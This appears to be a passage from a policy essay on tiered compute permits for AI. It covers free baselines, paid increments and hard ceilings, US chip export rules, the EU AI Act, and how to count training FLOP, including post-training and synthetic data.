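# Tiered compute permits: a free baseline, paid increments and a hard ceiling

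## The three parts of a tiered compute permit

A tiered compute permit regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through computing power, or compute, which developers need to train and run AI systems. Anyone may use compute up to a fixed amount, the free baseline, without paying or applying for anything. To use more, they need paid increments, which are blocks of further compute that come with a fee, a purchased permit or a quota. Use above a much higher limit, the hard ceiling, is unlawful regardless of payment. No country has enacted the three parts together, and no published proposal appears to combine them, though a few come close.

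### From free use to refusal

Suppose the law sets the baseline at 10^25 operations per training run and the ceiling at 10^27. (An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and both figures are only illustrations.) A start-up trains its first model with 2 × 10^24 operations and owes nothing. Its next model uses 4 × 10^25. The first 10^25 is still free, like the untaxed band of an income tax, and the company buys increments for the other 3 × 10^25. When it then plans a run of 2 × 10^27, the regulator refuses, however much the company is willing to pay. The start-up can either halve the run and pay for the operations above the baseline, or drop it.

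The baseline exempts small users from the permit system. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, advised regulators to exempt small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing, because controls there would burden privacy and economic growth too heavily. The increments make large use expensive or scarce. Regulators can set a fee and let developers decide how much compute to use, or issue a fixed stock of permits and let developers bid up the price.

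The ceiling is for cases where a fee is the wrong remedy. If a training run carried a real risk of mass death, a fee collected beforehand would compensate nobody, and it would not deter the richest developers, who are also the most able to attempt the run. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much.

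The scheme must also define the holder, which is the person, company group or country whose compute use the regulator adds up. It also needs an aggregation rule that sets which runs, sites and affiliates count toward the total. Without that rule, the start-up could divide its 4 × 10^25 run among four affiliated companies and claim four free baselines.

AI companies already sell access to their models in similar tiers. OpenAI has a free tier and five paid ones, which open once a customer has paid $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on AI systems in use. Anthropic's standard tiers stop at $200,000 a month. Customers can arrange monthly invoicing to go above that limit, but permit holders cannot exceed a hard ceiling.

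Two kinds of published proposal come nearest to the full scheme. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph proposes that a regulator identify high-stakes training runs by their compute and other signs of capability, cap the total compute available for such runs, and require developers to hold tradable permits for it. A risk weight, a multiplier based on independent evaluations, would require riskier developers to surrender more permits for the same compute. This scheme has a baseline and paid increments, but its cap applies to all developers' combined use, so one developer with enough money could buy a very large share of it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, lists the other kind: proposals by Miotti and by Aguirre that require licensing or monitoring for training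 runs above 10^25 operations and prohibit runs above 10^27. These proposals have a baseline and a ceiling but no price.

### The difference from a reporting threshold

Existing laws that mention compute mostly use it to trigger obligations. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that passes 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks, but may still train it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend this limited use. They argue that compute makes a good first filter because it tends to rise with capability and developers can estimate it before training. They think it is too crude to determine on its own which safeguards a developer must ultimately adopt, though they would accept precautions triggered by compute if regulators can lift them later. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats a threshold as a trigger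 for further scrutiny.

Setting the right compute threshold matters far more for a tiered permit than for a reporting rule. If a reporting threshold is too low, some harmless developers have to file forms and run tests unnecessarily. If a hard ceiling is too low, it prevents useful models from being built, and if it is too high, it allows dangerous ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes graded access to AI systems based mainly on what they can do, concludes that training compute "should set a floor, not a ceiling". Under that proposal, a large training run can move a system into a stricter tier, but a small training run cannot exempt a system from a stricter tier.

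So anyone who wants a hard ceiling has to show that scrutiny after the tripwire would come too late. Sastry and colleagues make part of this case when they explain why rules on the use of AI are not enough. Once a trained model exists, thieves can copy it and run it on modest, untraceable hardware. Some dangers could also arise inside the developer's company before release. These are good reasons to intervene before or during training, but they don't by themselves justify a fixed limit on operations, since a regulator could also halt a run based on test results.

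### Why regulators look to compute

Sastry and colleagues set out the general case for governing AI through compute in February 2024, when US chip export controls were already in force. AI depends on data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and nobody has a good measure of talent. Chips are physical objects, so a regulator can count them and look up their speeds, and whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much power. 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

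The supply chain is narrow as well. In 2020 Taiwan's TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC relies on, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. In a permit scheme, counting chips lets the regulator tell which tier a holder is in, and the ability to withhold chips lets it enforce the ceiling.

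Later events support the second point, though governments can withhold compute only as well as they police intermediaries. In November 2026 the US government tightened its rules on chips made for Chinese designers and on chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The same article describes a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, an intermediary that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, as evidence that capacity still reaches Chinese firms.

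### Stages and units

Developers use compute at several stages. In training, a model adjusts its internal numbers as it works through a large body of data. The first and broadest stage of training is called pre-training. Post-training then improves the model through methods such as fine-tuning on particular tasks and reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. One answer takes very little compute, but a popular model gives so many that the total can exceed the compute used to train it.

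The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. FLOP/s, operations per second, is the speed of the hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

An H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware that runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s, the speed of one H100. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) treats a limit of 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s as room for five H100s or sixteen of the older A100s, so sixteen A100s count as about five H100-equivalents.

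US export rules use another measure of speed, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million TPP is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s, which is the figure in UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*. ChinaTalk's figure is 760.

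Converting chips into FLOP takes two assumptions. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume they reach 40% of full speed, and assume the run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Each H100 then performs

0.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 7.8 × 10^6 s ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

| Size of training run | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 320 |
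| 10^25 FLOP | about 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 32,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 320,000 |

A developer with half the chips can finish the same run in twice the time, so a limit on speed and a limit on work are different rules. Miotti's proposal caps speed at 10^19 FLOP/s and work at 10^27 FLOP. Hardware running at that speed limit, about 10,000 H100s, would need almost eight years to reach the limit on work, so the speed limit would constrain a developer long before the limit on work did. At Aguirre's speed ceiling, which is ten times higher, the same run would take about nine and a half months.

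### Five aims and their numbers

Governments might adopt a tiered permit to prevent a catastrophe, slow AI progress, raise revenue, widen access or save energy. A statute can list all five aims in its preamble, but it will contain only one baseline, one price schedule and one ceiling, and the aims require different choices for each.

The ceiling matters most for preventing catastrophe, and it belongs just below the point where dangerous capabilities begin, but nobody knows where that point is. The prohibited levels listed in *How to Catch a GPU* run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, or from about 320 chips to 320,000. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶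 FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). A ceiling at 10^27 would not have stopped any of those models. The price of an increment hardly matters for preventing catastrophe, except that it can fund inspectors.

Slowing progress depends more on total compute, because researchers learn from many experiments as well as from the largest runs. Sastry and colleagues considered a yearly limit on the production of AI chips, but objected that it would raise chip prices and lead manufacturers to put off building factories that take years to replace. The cut would probably also have to be deep. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last, so laboratories that gave up a large share of their chips would be set back less than one might expect. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier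 AI Models* examines how many past algorithmic advances researchers could still have made under various compute limits, and concludes that limits alone are unlikely to slow such advances dramatically.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Holding training runs at their present size might therefore not bring the old pace back.

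To raise revenue, a permit system needs many payers who keep paying, which means a low baseline, a moderate price and preferably no ceiling. It also needs to charge for inference, which accounts for 60% to 90% of AI computing according to estimates from Google, Nvidia and Amazon that Sastry and colleagues collected. A charge on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would fall on a handful of companies. Supporters of a "compute tax" hope both to raise money and to slow automation, according to Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed*, but these goals conflict because the tax collects less if it discourages computing.

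A generous baseline does less for access than it seems to, because it exempts a university from a charge without supplying any chips. A tight quota would also raise the price of the chips the university hopes to rent. Access depends on how much compute the scheme gives away. Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving a fraction of existing capacity for poorer countries at a subsidised price. Christoph would spend the proceeds of permit auctions on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them, which would be useful but would not provide compute.

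A regulator that wants to save energy should count kilowatt-hours. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) recommends that developers report the energy and carbon from every training run and from later operating the model. A ceiling on the size of runs would save very little energy. A 10^27 FLOP run on 320,000 H100s uses about 0.9 terawatt-hours before cooling, based on the 1.3 kilowatts per chip implied by Nvidia's figures for an eight-chip server. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres consumed 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, so a run that size would have added about 0.2%.

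## Finding an authority to issue permits

An authority that runs a tiered permit must be able to find out how much compute each holder uses, charge for use above the free baseline and forbid use above the ceiling. A national legislature can grant those powers, but only over companies within its jurisdiction. Export-control agencies already count chips and refuse shipments. The nearest precedent is a US export rule from January 2025, which the government never enforced. Several states could also act together, or companies could agree on limits among themselves.

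| Authority | What it can reach | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| National legislature | Developers and data centres at home, and foreign models on sale there | Training abroad by companies that do no business in the country |
| Export-control agency | Chips going abroad and, in the US case, what their owners later do with them | Chips that stay at home, or that rivals make without the country's technology |
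| Coalition of chip-supplying states | Most new advanced chips | Chips already delivered, and suppliers outside the coalition |
| Treaty body | Members' data centres, if members admit inspectors | States that stay out or withdraw |
| Companies by agreement | The signatories' own training runs | Anyone who declines to sign or has second thoughts |

### Legislatures

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach of the laws that attach duties to a compute threshold, because it covers general-purpose models on the EU market wherever the developer trained them. A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the European Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, by up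 to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But its powers depend on the model reaching the EU market, so it could not stop a company from training a model with 10^27 operations in Texas and using it only there.

The Commission could not simply add a charge to the Act either. The Act rests largely on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, and that power excludes taxes. A compute tax would generally need a separate law and the consent of all 27 governments.

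California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. They must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would hardly deter a company that had already committed billions to a training run. According to McCandlish, the threshold misses most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The FRONTIER Act, pending in the US Congress, would likewise impose duties above a threshold without charging for compute.

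A full permit scheme in the United States would therefore need a new act of Congress to set the charges and make it an offence to exceed the ceiling. Congress could apply the act to American developers wherever they keep their servers.

### The export tiers of 2025

The nearest precedent is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office.

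The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed this requirement depending on where the buyer was based. Companies from 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on without permission. For China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, as well as Macau, the bureau kept its strict rules and its presumption that it would refuse licence applications. Buyers everywhere else, including India and Brazil, faced a series of steps.

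| Step | Limit | Approximate H100s | What the buyer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | A certificate that it was within the limit |
| Country quota | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 | A licence, which the bureau would normally grant until the quota ran out |
| Enlarged quota | Up to 1,580 million TPP | 100,000 | A licence, and security commitments from its government |
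| Approved data-centre company | 633 million TPP per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Vetting, and strict security at its sites |

In 2025, an exporter could have shipped 1,500 H100s to an Indian company without a licence. To ship 10,000, the exporter would have needed a licence, which the bureau would normally have granted while India's quota had room. Once the quota was full, the bureau would have refused. The company could then have applied for approved status, which came with its own, much larger limit.

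The rule had a free baseline, a quota above it and a ceiling, but no price. Buyers obtained more compute by accepting security conditions. To guard against hoarding, the bureau required applicants to show a firm purchase order, and a licence would normally expire after a year.

Chips bought under the baseline would not have counted towards a country's quota, because the bureau planned to count only the chips it had licensed, and small orders needed no licence. Ten buyers in one country that each took the full exemption in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have received about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the country's entire quota, without using any of it.

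The bureau set the limits for approved companies about twelve months, or one generation, behind the largest clusters it expected developers to need. These limits rise as the leading developers build more, so they preserve their lead but do not keep anyone below a fixed level of danger. By 2027 an approved company could have held 320,000 H100s in one country, enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days on the assumptions used earlier. Miotti and Aguirre would prohibit any larger run.

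Approved companies from the allied countries could also build across the middle group, but could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside the allied countries and no more than 7% in any one non-allied country. American companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Exporters would have needed a licence for the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bureau exempted published weights and any unpublished model weaker than the best published one, because an adversary would have no reason to steal it. The second exemption would have let the threshold rise as published models improved, without a new rule each time.

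None of this applied to a developer training in the United States. An American company could have bought a million chips for a site in Iowa without the bureau's permission. The bureau's powers under export law do not cover domestic purchases, which is the main reason an export agency cannot run the scheme alone.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, in the week exporters were due to start complying. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* describes opposition from chipmakers and from many of the more than 100 countries the rule had sorted into tiers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they could not necessarily count on American AI. The rule therefore offers evidence about design and politics, but not about whether the quotas would have worked.

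### Investment conditions and rented chips

In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent a draft replacement to other agencies for comment. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, exporters would have received quick approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each considerably faster than an H100. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have needed clearance before the exporter applied for a licence, and would have had to admit American inspectors. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more chips in one country would probably have had to wait for negotiations with the US government and invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. The department withdrew the draft in March.

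The investment condition came closer to a paid increment than anything in the 2025 rule. Earlier licences for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required a dollar of investment in the United States for every dollar spent on AI infrastructure in their own countries, and Tom's Hardware says that similar terms elsewhere would in effect have doubled buyers' costs. That estimate seems too high, because a buyer that invests in an American data centre owns an asset that can earn a return. The true cost is whatever the buyer loses by investing there instead of somewhere better. The condition also gives the regulator no money to pay inspectors.

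The replacement that did take effect, on 19 November 2026, has no country quotas and regulates customers who rent chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. The data centre may be anywhere in the world. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau will decide applications case by case, so the threshold is a baseline with a licence required above it, and there is no fee or fixed ceiling.

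WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the 2026 threshold of 12 million TPP is less than half the 2025 exemption. But the 2025 exemption was for ordinary buyers in the middle group, and Chinese companies could not use it. Under the 2026 threshold, Chinese companies can rent up to about 750 H100s without this particular licence.

The new rule goes further than its predecessor in adding up use. The bureau counts data centres together if they share resources and balance workloads as one system. It counts a foreign subsidiary as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in China, and it also considers anyone for whom the direct customer is training a model. Even so, lawyers describe the restricted customer differently. Katten writes of compute going to "a" restricted company, while Morrison Foerster refers to such companies in the plural.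 That difference could decide whether a data centre with three unrelated Chinese tenants, each renting 400 H100s, needs a licence. A permit statute should settle in its definitions whether unrelated customers' use is added together.

The bureau also claims authority over chips long after they leave the United States. If a data centre in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer, the bureau treats the change as a new transfer that requires a licence, even if no chips move. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this applies to chips already installed abroad. Data centres that were serving such customers above the threshold before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If a customer will not or cannot say who uses the machines, the supplier must resolve that doubt, or the bureau will presume that the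 supplier knew of the forbidden use.

The rule makes exceptions for favoured uses and owners. Data centres do not need the new licence to serve a system that only recommends products or content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. The rule also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but waives it for American-owned recipients if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that already needed licences before November.

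The same document formally repeals most of the 2025 rule. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes it as saying the rule "has never been enforced". The bureau kept the part that claims worldwide authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A permit scheme that relied on withholding chips would need that authority, because TSMC makes most of the best chips in Taiwan.

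It is uncertain whether the bureau may regulate rented compute at all. It used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it the power. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reported that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. It has not become law. WilmerHale concludes that the bureau's authority for every part of the new rule is unclear. The bureau maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited much of this renting, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sceptical of that position. A government that wanted permits to last would do better to pass the statute first.

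### Charging for a licence

The US government has already taken money from chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips in return for export licences. That December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. In January 2026 the administration made this a 25% tariff, which it could collect because chips bound for China would first enter the United States for testing.

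The charge takes the form of an import tariff because this avoids two legal problems, at least in theory. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act, which gives the bureau its powers, bars it from charging for licence applications.

The licence terms also limit the quantity sold to half the volume of the same product that the seller ships to American users (Federal Register, 2026). Together, the tariff and the limit only loosely resemble a paid increment under a cap. The charge is a flat share of the sale, so a company pays the same rate however many chips it has already bought. This makes it closer to a customs duty than to a permit price. Chinese buyers get no free amount of these chips, and the limit applies to each product's total sales in China, regardless of what any one company already holds. A charge on compute used inside the United States would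 at least avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes.

### Coalitions and treaties

A coalition of countries could cover the domestic developers that an export rule misses. Each member would pass its own law with the same baseline, prices and ceiling, and all would deny chips to buyers who ignored the limits. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands would be essential members because Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are based there. Japan and South Korea would strengthen the coalition because they supply important equipment and memory.

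The 2025 rule shows how such a group could offend friendly countries. Its favoured list included ten EU countries but not the other seventeen, although all of them belong to one market. The European Commission welcomed the rule's end, saying the rule would have relegated dozens of countries to "second-tier status", ABC News reported. A coalition could answer that complaint more easily if it sorted countries by their willingness to adopt the same permit law rather than by alliance.

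A treaty body could allocate quotas to states and set a common ceiling, but it would still depend on national governments to fine or prosecute developers. In practice it would coordinate the permit systems its members had already built, and it could add inspections, which rival states might trust more than each other's assurances. To begin sooner, governments could start with the coalition and write the treaty later.

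### Agreements between companies

Developers could set limits without waiting for a government. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it commits them to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and report to an independent committee of the board. None of those measures limits compute. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police.

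A moral commitment depends heavily on the people who made it. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia and resigned as its chief executive in November, less than two months later. His successor may well honour the accord, but nobody could sue over a breach. Developers would have a stronger incentive to break a limit on compute than a commitment to audits, because each would gain most by exceeding the limit while the others kept to it. No Chinese developer signed the accord.

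Competition law adds another difficulty. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers may struggle to prove it. Executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything, and US courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

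An actual pact to cap training runs would be much more exposed to antitrust challenges, since it would look like competitors agreeing to restrict output. Good intentions would be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a professional rule against competitive bidding, rejecting the engineers' argument that it protected the public from unsafe work. The six companies have agreed under the accord to meet regularly on safety standards, and their lawyers will presumably want those meetings to avoid chip purchases and the size of training runs. Congress could remove the risk by exempting such agreements from antitrust law, but if it were ready to do that, it could also consider setting the limits itself.

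### Would the work move abroad?

The usual objection to any national permit is that developers will train elsewhere. The country requiring the permit would then lose investment and still face the risk, with less power to inspect the work.

Something similar has already happened with chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the list of leading importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on sales to China. National Law Review attributes much of this to data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies, which could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them. Because the controls covered who owned the chips but not who used them, demand moved to other countries within a few years.

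This is good evidence about bans that leave a gap, but weaker evidence about fees. The Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the chips directly at any price, so they had a strong reason to go abroad. An American developer could pay a modest fee. To avoid it, the developer would have to find land, electricity and a willing host for perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips, then wait for the site to be built. A developer determined to exceed a hard ceiling would have more reason to go abroad, because it could not pay for permission at home.

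The authority can make moving compute abroad less useful by attaching the permit to the company. If Congress counted all the compute used by a developer and its affiliates, a site in Norway would fall under the same ceiling as one in Nevada. To escape the ceiling, a developer would also have to move its headquarters and ownership, which is possible but much harder to disguise. The November rule already identifies Chinese customers by their ultimate parent, wherever they rent compute.

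The main way to reach foreign developers who were never within the country's jurisdiction is through the chip supply. A developer planning a run of 10^27 FLOP would have to buy or rent chips from a supply chain that passes through a few countries, and those countries can make the sale conditional on the buyer accepting the same limits. Countries that host data centres may cooperate too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

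The reply is strongest for a very high ceiling and weakest for a low baseline. Suppliers would notice an order for 320,000 chips, but they could easily miss a few thousand bought through intermediaries, and the Megaspeed case suggests that much larger purchases can also go unnoticed for a while. Using leverage over supply may also weaken it. A buyer who expects to need permission for the next order has a reason to look for another supplier, and the coalition would have no control over chips bought from outside it. Nvidia and AMD argued in 2025 that limits would push countries towards Chinese chips, though they had an obvious interest in saying so.

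## Choosing what to count

An authority that can issue permits must next decide what to count. A company that runs 50,000 H100s for a whole year at 40% of full speed performs about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the law sets a free baseline of 10^25 FLOP for each training run, the company could use that compute to train about sixty models of 10^25 FLOP each and pay nothing, but it would pay for more than 98% of the same compute if the baseline applied to its yearly total.

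### Five candidate units

FLOP per training run is the unit in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. It suits a hard ceiling because it measures what went into one model. The developer has the best records, but a cloud company could also estimate the size of a customer's run from data about the job. Regulators may need new legal powers to get those estimates, according to Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A count per run leaves out earlier experiments and everything the developer does with the finished model.

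FLOP per holder per year includes experiments and failed runs, and it can include inference. It suits a charge because an operation costs the same however the company divides up its work. But the total doesn't show how much compute went into any one model. Our company's 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP could be four large runs or ten thousand small experiments. Only the holder can supply the full total, since each cloud company sees just its own part. The law should measure use over a rolling twelve months, because under calendar years a run that spans New Year could use two years' free baselines.

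A yearly count raises the question of which operations to include. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider how to limit only the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They prefer this to counting everything an AI company does because it leaves companies free to use the rest of their compute for safety research and for giving outsiders access to their models, though they acknowledge that counting everything would be simplest and hardest to get around. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, and they would ignore activities that use very little compute.

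The narrower definition requires officials to judge what each job was for, which they cannot learn by counting chips. Companies have some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor such figures. I expect disputes about the categories once money depends on them, so a charge should probably cover all AI computing. A scheme meant only to slow research may have to use the narrower definition and accept the disputes.

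A cluster's FLOP/s measures its capacity. The 50,000 H100s run at 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s at full speed. A regulator can work this out from the number and type of chips before training starts, and roughly check it against the site's power supply. A limit on speed doesn't cap the total work, but it gives inspectors more time to stop a dangerous run. If the charge were on speed, the owner of an idle cluster would pay as much as the owner of a busy one.

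One option is to count the chips a company holds, in H100-equivalents, including those still in a warehouse or spread over several sites. Sellers, customs officers and data-centre owners can all count them. But the total does not show whether the chips are used to train models or forecast the weather, and their owner may rent them all to someone else. A chip count is therefore better for identifying who could carry out a large training run than who has done so.

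The remaining candidate is inference compute. The company that runs a model can calculate it from the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes, and a data-centre owner can report the chip time. Inference compute reflects how heavily people use AI and partly determines what a model can do, but measuring it cannot detect a dangerous model that nobody has run yet.

### Estimating the size of a run

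A regulator can estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method is the conversion from chips to FLOP described earlier. The other method uses the approximation

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

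Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 5,000 H100s for 90 days. The hardware method gives 1.55 × 10^25 FLOP, using the usual assumption that the chips run at 40% of full speed. The parameter method gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both figures and would compare their geometric mean, the square root of their product, with the legal threshold. In this example, the geometric mean is 1.36 × 10^25. In a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. When two estimates differ by that much, their geometric mean is within a factor of about 1.2 of each. They consider that accurate enough for thresholds that are ten times apart. A wide gap between the two figures would be a reason for the regulator to look more closely.

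The hardware and parameter methods can differ too much to be used interchangeably for billing. With a free baseline of 10^25 FLOP, the developer in the example would pay for 0.55 × 10^25 FLOP under the hardware method but only 0.2 × 10^25 under the parameter method. A permit law should therefore name one method for charging. The hardware method is the better choice because it normally includes all the computation, whatever the developer calls it. The developer could then claim deductions, with records to support them.

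### Post-training and synthetic data

The AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training but does not specify which computations to include. Erben and colleagues would count everything by default. In doubtful cases, they would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that are made for this model and depend on its current state.

Post-training clearly counts under this rule, since it changes the parameters. It used to take a small share of training compute. By one estimate, supervised fine-tuning, one stage of post-training, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Meta's Llama 3 405B. By contrast, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

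The question about inputs matters even more for AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching possible continuations before each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the resulting move took only about 10^11 FLOP. A regulator who counted only the parameter updates would have recorded roughly 1/540 of the compute. A language model trained by reinforcement learning can similarly produce many attempts at a problem and learn from the successful ones, so the attempts should count too.

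Synthetic data, which is training data generated by AI models, is harder to classify. The Allen Institute for AI post-trained its Tülu 405B model partly on graded answers to a set of prompts. The answers came from other companies' models and from an earlier stage of Tülu, and another capable model graded them. Erben and colleagues count the compute used for the final tuning but not the compute that produced the prompts, answers and grades, because they treat these as data that other developers could largely reuse.

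That seems too generous for the answers Tülu generated, which depended on the state of the model its developers were improving. A clearer rule would count the compute behind data that a developer generates mainly for its own model, and exclude data sets that were already available to others. Erben and colleagues do count the teacher model's compute in distillation, where a larger "teacher" model guides a smaller one by supplying its probabilities for each possible answer.

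They would also let developers leave minor techniques out of detailed tracking if these together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks about them. This saves paperwork in a reporting system, but in a permit system it could leave almost 20% of the compute uncounted. A post-training stage like R1's would be right at the limit, even though it gave the model much of its reasoning ability. A permit law could allow rough estimates for small items but should still include them in the total.

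### Earlier models in a lineage

Developers often build a new model by training an old one further. If only the latest stage counted, a developer could exceed any ceiling in small steps, so the ceiling has to apply to the total compute used across the model's whole lineage.

One published proposal counts about as much computation as possible. It sets two thresholds. Inspectors must oversee any run above the first, and runs above the second, higher threshold are forbidden by default. Both apply to "compute graph size", which includes all the computation in a model's causal history back to before September 2021. The total covers any earlier model that the developer is fine-tuning, any model that generated some of the training data, and any models behind those. A developer can skip this accounting only by starting from random numbers and using data that provably existed before September 2021.

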